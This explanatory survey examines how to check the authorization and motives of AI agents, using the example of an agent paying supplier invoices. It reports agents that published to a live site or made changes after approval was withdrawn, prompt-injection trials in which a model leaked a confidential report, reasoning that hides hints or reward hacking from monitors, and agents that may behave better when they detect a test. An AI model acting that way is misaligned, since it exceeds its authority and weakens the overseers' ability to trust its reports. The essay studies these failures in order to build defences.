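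| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

A notice works very well for the three strongest models. A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12.

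The first column makes the agents look worse than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. A human agent with no notice of the change would still have had legal authority. Santos-Grueiro counts an action as unauthorised if the owner's records no longer allow it, whatever the agent could have known. That is the right test for whether the payment service should release Ana's money, but not for whether her agent acted reasonably. The other 14 runs are better evidence about the agents because the information was available. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in 8 of them, and Sonnet in 9.

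With commit-time authorization, there were no unauthorised changes, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In a separate coding test, the approval to publish to the live site disappeared without warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published anyway in all 12 runs where the service checked only that the files were unchanged. With the full check, they never published to the live site, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test site instead, as their instructions allowed. Ana's agent could similarly respond to a refusal by asking her.

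Ordinary success scores can miss actions taken after approval is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the first change in three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Four of the five models still made the change every time, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

The protection sometimes blocks harmless actions. In one test, a change to a part of the record that the agent hadn't read invalidated the approval. In another, the agent grouped two approved changes, and the first blocked the second by changing the record's version. Ana's company should tie approvals to the details that matter, such as the amount and account, rather than to everything in the invoice record. The delay is negligible. Compared with a direct check of the same evidence, the system added less than a millisecond on average to a process that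 took about 50 milliseconds.

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In 5 cases, something relevant changed after the approval. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval never covered what the agent did. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so these proportions may not be typical. Still, they suggest that binding an approval to an exact action matters at least as much as checking that the approval is recent.

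### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) treats a justification as an unused permission. In its policy language, the user and the application each list the actions they permit, with limits on how often the agent may take each one. An action needs a permission on both lists. A core program written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, decides whether to allow each tool call before it runs.

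For Ana, each list could permit one payment to the account returned by a designated lookup in the supplier record. An account number from an email wouldn't qualify, because it didn't come from that lookup. If a second lookup returned a different account, the system would block payments to both accounts for the rest of the task. A failed payment would still use up the permission. This would be inconvenient if the bank's website crashed, but it would stop the agent from paying twice when the first payment went through and the confirmation was lost.

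The company can also require Ana to approve the exact call. The approval works once and covers particular stored values, so the agent can't use it to pay the replacement invoice. But the agent could still pay the old one, because the approval doesn't require the invoice to still be in force and the verified model has no step for withdrawing an approval. Agenra is therefore better suited to limiting what an agent may do than to detecting that the reason for an action no longer holds.

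Its most original feature is a check on changes to the policy. Suppose the first permission allows one payment to the supplier Bolt, and the second allows one to the supplier Acme. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. The system always uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent pays Acme first, it uses up the widened permission. It can then no longer make the legitimate payment to Bolt, but it can make a bad second payment to Acme.

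Agenra tries to prove that every sequence of actions possible under the old policy remains possible under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 policy changes that they wrote themselves. Agenra certified all 21 changes that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified policy can still be unsafe, because raising the limit from one payment to two, for example, preserves every old sequence but also allows a double payment.

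A separate analysis searches for forbidden sequences up to a fixed length. In a small model of supplier payments, it explored 54 states and found a way to complete the task but no violation. After the researchers widened the permissions, it found a forbidden sequence, which they confirmed by running it. The search slows quickly as the sequences get longer. In a report-delivery example, going from six events to eight increased the time from under a second to over two and a half minutes.

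In trials with live models and no guard, a Qwen model sent a confidential report in 15 of 20 attacks and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it. A guard the researchers wrote by hand did just as well, so these trials support using a guard but not the Agenra language in particular. Under attack, Qwen completed the legitimate task in 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard.

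### What the proofs cover

All three projects use Lean, but each still depends on parts that nobody has proved correct.

| Work | What Lean checks | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alglave and Cousot | Encodings of the theorems, though not the proof that checking a merge is hard | The company's inputs, and the match between the theory and the separate software library |
| Santos-Grueiro | In a model, no action takes effect without a complete justification, and each reservation works only once | The people and services that issue approvals, the Python programs, and the policy's list of relevant facts |
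| Shivakumar and colleagues | Key properties of the core program that decides on each call, and the certificates for policy changes | The Python translation, the descriptions of the tools, human reviewers, and the Lean compiler |

Agenra has the smallest gap between proof and practice because the functions in its proofs are the ones that run. Santos-Grueiro proves theorems about a model and tests separate Python services against it. Neither guarantee covers an action that bypasses the guard, so the company must make sure that the agent can't move money without going through it.

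None of these proofs shows that the policy is what the principal wanted. Shivakumar and colleagues' first policy for delivering a report required that the text the agent sent be public, but not that it be the report. When they replayed calls from their trials, this policy allowed five that the hand-written guard stopped. They then required the text to come from the program that removes confidential details. This stopped all five, but it would still have let the agent send a cleaned-up version of an unrelated document. Preventing that took another rule. The core program enforced its policy correctly throughout.

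The same could happen with Ana's word "matches". If the company records it as "the invoice and the order have the same total", a proof can show that the totals were equal and that her approval was in force when the money moved. This settles for an auditor whether the payment service followed its policy. But if Ana meant that the delivery had to match too, a payment of €2,000 for 38 chairs would pass every check and still not be what she asked for.

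## Testing whether the agent acted for the stated reason

Even when Ana's payment service checks a payment correctly, the check doesn't show why her agent made it. Suppose she confirms the recorded account at 9:30, and this time nothing changes before noon. Two agents in this position each compare the invoice with the order, log the term [r·((k·x)·y)]:p, and pay €2,000 to the recorded account.

Both agents have a good reason to pay, since Ana asked them to and the invoice matches. The first agent pays for that reason. The second pays only because the email in Acme's name ends with the line "Urgent: please pay within the hour". It would not have paid without that line, and with the line it would have paid even if the invoice hadn't matched.

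### What makes a reason the agent's reason

Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common accounts are causal, meaning that the reason must produce or sustain the belief in an appropriate way. Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* applies the idea to actions. You might have several good reasons to take an umbrella, including the rain, but take it only because it goes with your outfit. Causation seems the natural way to distinguish the reason you acted on from the others you had.

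But a reason can cause an action without the agent acting for that reason. In Blake-Turner's example, Diana drafts a scathing reply to an irritating email without intending to send it. The thought of how good it would feel to send it makes her finger tremble, and she clicks "Send" by accident. The thought was a reason to send the email and caused her to send it, but she didn't send it for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Software could have one too. If a bug submitted the payment form whenever the agent wrote the word "matches", the match would cause the payment without being the agent's reason for it.

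There are several proposed solutions:

- Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes Diana's thought. But if the agent infers the match from the documents and then pays because of the match, the payment isn't based on the documents either.
- Ru Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, requires the reason to cause the belief *because* the person thinks it supports that belief.
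- Others require the action to manifest a disposition to treat the consideration as a reason. Someone with this disposition would normally cite the reason if asked, and would stop if it turned out to be false. Critics doubt that we can explain "manifest" without already knowing how to exclude deviant chains.

Doxastic accounts don't require causation, only a belief that the reason is a good one. They draw support from Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer reads in the cards that the client is innocent of the eighth, and believes it. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognises that it is sound, but the murders are so horrible that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, since the lawyer holds the belief solely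 because of the cards.

Ana's second agent is like the lawyer, with the urgent line playing the role of the cards. If the agent believes that the match is a good reason to pay, a doxastic account applied to actions implies that it paid for that reason. This makes the motive test too easy to pass, since a language model can write that the match is a good reason regardless of what caused it to pay. People can also hold such beliefs without basing anything on them. Ezekiel, a cult member, accepts his leader's claim that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, but accepting this doesn't make his other beliefs rest on it. The causal account is therefore the better guide for an auditor, even without a full solution to the problem of deviant causal chains.

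### Three formalisms, one verdict

None of the main formalisms distinguishes the two agents:

- In justification logic, t:p has the same truth value for both agents, because they have the same possible worlds and the same admissible evidence.
- In an evidence model, both agents have the same beliefs, because they hold the same documents, including the email.
- In an argumentation framework, Ana's reply defeats the argument for holding the payment in both cases, so the same argument for paying succeeds.

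Giordani's distinction between support and acceptance doesn't separate the two agents, because the second also accepts that the documents support payment. The documents just aren't why it pays. To represent this difference, a formalism needs a way to connect the reason to the action.

### Proving as something an agent does

Justification stit logic ("stit" is short for "sees to it that") takes a step in this direction by treating the production of a proof as an action. Olkhovikov and Wansing set out its basics in *Inference as Doxastic Agency. Part I* (2019). In *Part II*, they describe proving something in this logic as seeing to it that a proof is publicly available.

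Olkhovikov (2017), in *Stit logic of justification announcements*, compares the public record to a whiteboard. At each moment several futures are possible, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. The notation is:

- Et: the proof t is going up on the whiteboard or is already there.
- [j]F: agent j's present choice guarantees F.
- □F: F holds in every future still possible, and ◇F: F holds in at least one. (This box has nothing to do with belief.)

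Two further notions follow:

- Prove(j, t, A) = [j]Et ∧ ◇¬Et ∧ t:A
- Proven(t, A) = □Et ∧ t:A

Agent j proves A by t if t is a proof of A, j's choice guarantees that t is posted, and t might not have been posted. Once t is posted in every possible future, A has been proven by t.

The formula t:p names no agent, and *Explicit justification stit logic* (Olkhovikov 2017) shows that it has the same truth value in every future possible at a given moment. It can therefore be true even if no one has read the documents. Prove(j, t, p), by contrast, requires agent j to have produced the derivation. If an agent pays out of habit and constructs its proof an hour later, Proven(t, p) is false at the moment of payment, so an auditor can tell from the record that the proof came after the payment.

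But Ana's second agent posted its derivation before it paid. Both agents proved p by t and then paid, and the logic has no operator for "paid because of t". It also represents only what agents write on the public whiteboard, so it omits the private notebooks, where the second agent's real motive would be.

The shared whiteboard causes a further problem for companies that want two agents to check each payment independently. If the first agent has posted t, the second can't count as proving p by t, because t is now on the board in every possible future. In *A completeness result for implicit justification stit logic* (2017), where formulas don't specify which proof an agent used, even a different proof of p wouldn't count, so the record would show only one check.

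### Reading the agent's reasoning

The obvious way to discover a model's motive is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests whether this works. Researchers gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

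Other results are more encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, during coding tasks to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses a Google DeepMind paper which found that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Reasoning about simple invoices may therefore be less faithful, since a current model can probably compare two short documents without writing anything down.

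Training can also make reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

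We can use these figures to estimate how much an auditor learns when the reasoning doesn't mention the urgent line. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the line influenced the agent, and assume that an agent it didn't influence never says it did. If a fraction q of influenced agents don't mention the line, then the probability that the line influenced an agent that doesn't mention it is q/(1 + q).

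| Source of the figure | Silent when moved (q) | Chance that the line moved a silent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hints | 75% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1, hints | 61% | 38% |
| Google's run, start of training | 11.2% | 10% |
| Google's run, end of training | 36.4% | 27% |

None of these experiments involved payments, and the older models are well behind today's, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the numbers differ enough that an auditor would need this agent's own figure, which could change with the next round of training. An admission is much stronger evidence, so Ana has good reason to worry if the second agent writes "the email wants this within the hour, so I'll pay now".

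Written reasoning may also become less complete. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it reason partly outside the usual sequence of written steps.

### Checking the claims and ignoring the motive

One response is to stop asking what moved the agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, require an agent to attach a structured explanation to each proposed action. A server compares its claims with facts that it holds independently, and gives no weight to how persuasive the explanation sounds. For Ana's payment, the agent would have to state:

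- its purpose, which the server compares with a record of her request
- the most it could pay, which must be at least the amount of the transfer and at most the amount she authorised
- the company rules it relies on, which must match the current policy
- any untrusted material it read, such as the email, which must match the server's own record

If any claim contradicts an important fact, the server refuses the action. A person reviews the action if it is high-risk or if something is uncertain or missing. Otherwise the action can go ahead if the ordinary permission checks also allow it, because even a good explanation can never widen the agent's permissions.

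Zhu and Wang compared the full system with three weaker versions. The first column shows how many of 96 constructed contradictions each version approved. The second shows how many of 48 each version passed on to a separate system that could only create drafts.

| What the server requires | Approved, of 96 | Passed on as drafts, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 | 48 |
| A correctly formatted explanation | 55 | 44 |
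| An explanation that matches the proposed action | 35 | 28 |
| All the checks | 0 | 0 |

The perfect scores show that the program follows its specification, because the same rules determined the expected answers. The weaker versions are more informative. Even an accurate description of the action isn't enough, because the agent can truthfully describe a payment that Ana never requested.

These explanations were also hard for models to write. Across four models, the server's verdict matched the expected one in 71 of 96 first attempts, but in only 66 of 96 after the models received feedback and tried again.

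Both of Ana's agents would get the same verdict. The explanation includes a field for whether untrusted material influenced the decision, but the server has nothing to check the answer against, so it only records it. The second agent can list the email, deny that it had any influence, and pass every check. Zhu and Wang accept this limit because they designed the system assuming that models can't reliably report their own reasoning.

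### Changing the reason to see what happens

The other response is to test for causation directly by changing the alleged reason and running the agent again with a simulated bank. The hint experiments work this way. In the invoice case, an auditor can vary both the match and the urgent line. The table adds two more agents, one that pays if it has either reason and one that pays only if it has both.

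| Does the invoice match? | Is the urgent line there? | First agent (match) | Second agent (urgency) | Either reason | Both reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Yes | No | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| No | Yes | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| No | No | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

All four agents act the same way in the first row, which shows what actually happened, so that row can't distinguish them. Changing one thing at a time isn't enough either. The agent that pays for either reason still pays when the auditor removes only the match or only the line, so it seems that neither reason mattered, though each is enough on its own. McCain's definition deals with this by setting aside redundant causes, which in practice means running all four combinations of match and line. With n possible reasons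 there are 2ⁿ combinations, so adding Ana's request and her confirmation of the account brings the total to 16.

Each combination also needs repeated runs, because a language model can behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent never pays a mismatched invoice in 20 runs, its true rate of paying them could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a bad payment.

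A reason can also be good only by luck. In another of Blake-Turner's examples, Geri defuses a bomb by cutting the blue wire, which is right for this type of bomb, but Geri believes that cutting any blue wire defuses any bomb. Similarly, an agent might pay because the invoice matches, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Such an agent passes all four tests above, and only a run without Ana's request shows that it would pay unasked.

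Even a complete set of runs leaves some doubt. A deviant chain can produce the right pattern, as with the bug triggered by the word "matches". The agent might also recognise an altered invoice as a test and behave better than usual. And the runs are good but indirect evidence of why the agent paid at noon, since they only show what it does under the tested conditions. Zhu and Wang cite AttriGuard, a system that applies causal attribution to agents' actions, but they designed their own checks to work even if attribution fails.

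### Whether the motive matters

Epistemologists generally hold that a belief isn't justified unless the person bases it on a good reason. If the same holds for actions, the second agent's payment lacks warrant, even though Ana asked for it and the evidence supported it.

This seems wrong as a verdict on the payment. Ana owed the money, confirmed the account and wanted the agent to pay in full. Her accountant has no reason to reverse the transfer after discovering that an urgent email prompted it. The request and the evidence give sufficient reason for the payment, whatever prompted the agent to make it, so the first five tests should be enough to approve it.

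The motive test should instead determine how much Ana trusts the agent with the next invoice, since the second agent would try to pay a forged one if it carried the same urgent line. On this view, Lehrer and Goldman are each partly right. A court should accept the lawyer's argument for his client's innocence because it is sound, but nobody should hire him for the next case if he will decide that one by the cards too.

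An auditor who keeps the two verdicts separate can also see what evidence each one requires. To approve a payment, the auditor needs the documents, the approvals and the checks at the moment of payment. To trust the agent, the auditor needs evidence from many runs, because an agent with a bad motive can still produce a perfect record of one payment. Ana's second agent is an ordinary version of a case imagined by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, in which a demon leaves you with true beliefs and good reasons for them but makes you hold those beliefs for bad reasons.

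The agent's motive matters even if the payment service checks every condition the company has written down. Those checks would block the forged invoice whatever the motive, but the agent still has to notice problems that nobody listed, such as an odd phrase in a supplier's message, and ask Ana about them. An agent that pays whenever an email sounds urgent is unlikely to ask.

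## When an agent reasons about its own justifications

Suppose Ana's company trusts an agent and wants it to hand its work over to a newer one. The old agent's rule is to pay only if it can prove that the payment is warranted. The new agent follows the same rule and uses the same logic.

The old agent would accept any proof the new one could produce, so it should approve the new agent. But if the old agent acts only on what it can prove, it must first prove that the new agent's proofs will be right, and it generally can't prove this even about its own.

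### What a system can't prove about itself

Let S be the formal system that both agents use, and suppose it includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols, which you can code as a number, so S can express statements about its own proofs. From here on, □F means "S has a proof of F" rather than "the agent believes F". As before, ⊥ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

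Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent S can't prove ¬□⊥, the statement of its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows more generally that S can prove □F → F ("if F is provable, then F is true") only when it can prove F.

The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- If S proves F, then S proves □F.
- S proves □(F → G) → (□F → □G).
- S proves □F → □□F.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel found a way to write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not provable". The same method produces a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then F". Now suppose that S proves □F → F. Then S proves each of these lines:

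1. □F → F, by assumption
2. L ↔ (□L → F), by the choice of L
3. □L → □(□L → F), from line 2 and the first two facts
4. □L → (□□L → □F), from line 3 and the second fact
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact
6. □L → □F, from lines 4 and 5
7. □L → F, from lines 6 and 1
8. L, from lines 7 and 2
9. □L, because S has just proved L
10. F, from lines 7 and 9

If F is ⊥, then □F → F is another way to write ¬□⊥, the statement that the system is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system that proved □F → F for every F would prove every sentence, so no consistent system can do it.

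This doesn't mean that S has proved anything false. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (Nogina, 2014) explains where the gap comes from. □F means that some number codes a proof of F. But the axioms of arithmetic can't rule out structures that contain extra "nonstandard" numbers after 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, a nonstandard number passes the test for coding a proof of ⊥, although it corresponds to no finite string that anyone could write down.

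The derivation works for belief too, if belief obeys the same three rules. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief obey them. These logics also include □⊥ → ⊥, which for belief means that the agent never believes a contradiction. If the language allows self-referential sentences, ⊥ follows from this axiom by Löb's theorem. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. Any such repair must give up part of what the derivation used, so the agent loses some ability to reason about its own beliefs.

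### What explicit proofs change

The Logic of Proofs has the factivity axiom t:F → F, which looks very similar to □F → F. Its arithmetical interpretation shows why the axiom is safe. Each term t becomes a number that codes a proof, and t:F becomes the statement that this number codes a proof of F. For any particular t and F, there are two cases:

- t is a proof of F. Then S can prove F by writing out that proof, so it can also prove t:F → F.
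- t isn't a proof of F. Then S can establish this by calculation, so it proves ¬(t:F), and t:F → F follows.

Nogina studies a logic that contains both t:F and □F, and proves that each of its theorems becomes a theorem of Peano arithmetic under this interpretation. In the interpretation, one proof may establish several statements, and the sum of any two proofs is a proof that establishes everything either one does.

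However, S gets this assurance for only one proof at a time. It can prove t:F → F for proof number 1, for proof number 2, and so on forever. The general statement "for every t, if t is a proof of F, then F" is equivalent to □F → F, which Löb's theorem blocks unless S already proves F. Mixed formulas show exactly where the limit lies:

| Principle | Meaning | Does arithmetic prove every instance? |
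|---|---|---|
| t:F → F | If t is a proof of F, then F | Yes |
| t:□F → F | If t is a proof that F is provable, then F | Yes |
| □(t:F) → F | If it is provable that t proves F, then F | No |
| □F → F | If F is provable, then F | No |

The third principle fails when F is ⊥. Arithmetic proves that t is not a proof of ⊥, so t:⊥ is equivalent to ⊥, and the formula becomes the consistency statement □⊥ → ⊥.

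Löb's theorem can itself be written as a formula, □(□F → F) → □F. Nogina shows that two of its boxes can become terms:

x:(□F → F) → l(x):F

Here l(x) is a proof computed from x, so anyone who proves that F's provability implies its truth can construct a proof of F. The box inside the brackets can't become a term as well. Suppose that it could, and let F be ⊥:

1. x:(u:⊥ → ⊥) → v:⊥, the supposed fully explicit version
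2. c:(u:⊥ → ⊥), because u:⊥ → ⊥ is a factivity axiom and the constant c is a reason for it
3. v:⊥, from lines 1 and 2, with c in place of x throughout
4. ⊥, from line 3 by factivity

Some justification logics have a fully explicit counterpart of Löb's principle, but they lack factivity. Shamkanov (2016), in *A realization theorem for the Gödel-Löb provability logic*, was the first to prove that every theorem of provability logic has such a counterpart. Fitting (2020), in *A Second GL Justification Logic*, gives another version, for which nobody had found a semantics. Adding factivity to Fitting's logic would make it inconsistent, by the argument just given. Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics*, describes a related logic in which t:F means only that F is provable in arithmetic, so t no longer identifies the kind of checkable proof an auditor would prefer.

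Ghari also shows that self-reference can cause trouble even with explicit reasons. Let δ be equivalent to "x is not a reason for δ". If x were a reason for δ, then δ would be true by factivity, so x would not be a reason for it. Therefore x is not a reason for δ, and δ is true. This argument, which we can call t, is itself a reason for δ. That is consistent as long as t and x are different, but Ghari's logic allows us to replace x with t while leaving δ unchanged, which produces a contradiction. The Logic of Proofs avoids this problem because, in arithmetic, replacing x in a sentence about proof x produces a different sentence. The basic logic J, which seemed best for Ana's records because it has no factivity axiom, stays consistent even with Ghari's self-referential sentences.

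### Checking a proof and trusting a prover

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only when it has established some sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same system S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows □A, but it can't infer A from this. It has to ask for the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

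This isn't a problem for Ana's payments, because the proofs are short. It would be if the proof were astronomically long, though even then the machine might have a short proof that the long one exists.

An obvious remedy is to let □A permit whatever A permits. This is a sensible rule if S is sound, and it resembles the valid principle t:□F → F, since the machine acts only when it has a proof of □A. But Weaver gives two cases that the rule doesn't cover:

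- The machine proves "A or □A" without proving either part. Both parts would permit the action, but the machine has no rule for the combination.
- The machine proves that each instance of a general statement is provable, but can't prove the general statement. For every number g, S can prove that "g is not a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. It can't conclude that no number is a proof of 0 = 1, because that would prove its own consistency.

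Weaver solves this by adding a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The axioms let the machine go from A to "A is assertible" but not back. The extended system can prove that all its theorems, and even its own consistency, are assertible. It avoids contradiction partly because "A is assertible" doesn't imply A and because it doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This covers the assistant's report and both difficult cases.

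The drawback is that this last rule is a decision by the designers rather than a theorem. The machine acts as though assertible sentences were true, but the system can't prove that they are. The designers also need the original axioms to be true, not merely consistent. If they start from arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

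### Approving a successor that acts

Handing over the power to act is harder, because the old agent has to approve decisions that nobody has made yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this problem in 2013, in a paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors like themselves. In their formulation, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that doing so will achieve its goal. Let G be the goal that only warranted payments leave Ana's account, and let b be the statement that the new agent makes a certain payment. The old agent reasons as follows:

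1. The new agent makes the payment only if it has proved b → G, so b implies □(b → G).
2. To approve the new agent, the old agent has to prove b → G for any payment that the new agent might make.
3. It could do so if it could prove □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that only if it can already prove b → G.

The old agent would have to examine every possible payment in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

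The old agent can avoid this problem by using a stronger system, S plus an axiom that whatever S proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses S. But that successor can approve only agents with a still weaker system, so ten levels of strength allow only nine handovers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents whose power never falls below a chosen level. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

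Weaver's own construction is similar. The first agent has to prove only that an action makes it assertible that it is assertible that… G, with "it is assertible that" repeated κ₁ times. The second agent's standard has κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and so on. Each handover uses up one repetition, which lets all the agents use the same system. If κ₁ were an ordinary number, the repetitions would eventually run out, so Weaver never gives it a definite value and suggests thinking of it as a very large number. This is consistent, but it is hard to see how an auditor could use a guarantee with an unspecified number of layers. Weaver doubts that the problem, as posed, has any standard solution.

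An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a proof of □F → F to rely on its successor, because it can be 99% confident in a sentence without proving it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes logical induction, a method that prices mathematical sentences like stocks while a slow process of deduction reveals which ones are theorems. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have proved a tiling theorem for agents that use updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance rather than one action at a time. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

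Those assumptions include coherent probabilities and logical omniscience, which no real agent has. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace omniscience with learning, so that the agent's average error shrinks to zero over time. This still requires assumptions about how the agent's decisions in different situations are related. A guarantee about average error is also weak for payments, because the agent could keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they became rare enough.

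Ana's company has a much simpler option, which Weaver also mentions. It can let the new agent produce proofs but not act on them. The payment service would check one proof per payment and make the payment itself, so nobody would have to approve the new agent's reasoning in advance.

The old agent could also approve a limited kind of reasoning in advance. The derivations for Ana's invoice use only propositional logic, and arithmetic can prove that propositional logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The Löbian obstacle arises when the successor's system is as strong as the one used to judge it, and comparing an invoice with an order doesn't require a system that strong. The new agent could still reach a false conclusion, though, by reasoning correctly from a forged email.

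### Agents that learn

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems with a mechanical list of axioms, enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs, and strict rules for drawing conclusions. A language model isn't such a system, so the theorem doesn't stop it from trusting a successor. It can write "everything my successor concludes will be true", and no contradiction follows, because it doesn't automatically accept every consequence of what it writes. But the sentence is very weak evidence that the successor can be trusted, since the model could just as easily write it about a terrible one.

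If a model writes proofs for a checker such as Lean, the theorem limits what Lean's logic can prove about itself. It doesn't limit how good the model can become at finding proofs. It also doesn't prevent anyone from using Lean to prove that a payment program follows a fixed policy, since that proof doesn't have to show that Lean's logic is sound.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof-based agents are a useful model, since AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic. It adds that proofs about the outside world rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right for most of what can go wrong with an invoice, since arithmetic can't establish whether the email is genuine.

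Learned agents still face the practical problem of trusting a successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as part of "robust delegation", along with the problem of a person trying to build an AI system that will help with their goals. The hardest cases arise when the successor is more intelligent than whoever has to judge it. But the known obstacles for learned agents are statistical. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that edits itself to perform better can also become harder to correct. If its edits keep enlarging the range of behaviour it can learn, a limited number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations.

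Researchers who build self-improving agents mostly select changes by testing them rather than proving they are improvements. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems favoured the versions with the best scores on programming benchmarks, on the assumption that these would lead to the best later versions. Wang and colleagues found that a version's benchmark score doesn't reliably show its potential for further improvement. Ana's company could make a similar mistake if it let an agent choose its own replacement because the agent had handled invoices well. The company would do better to test the new agent on altered invoices first.
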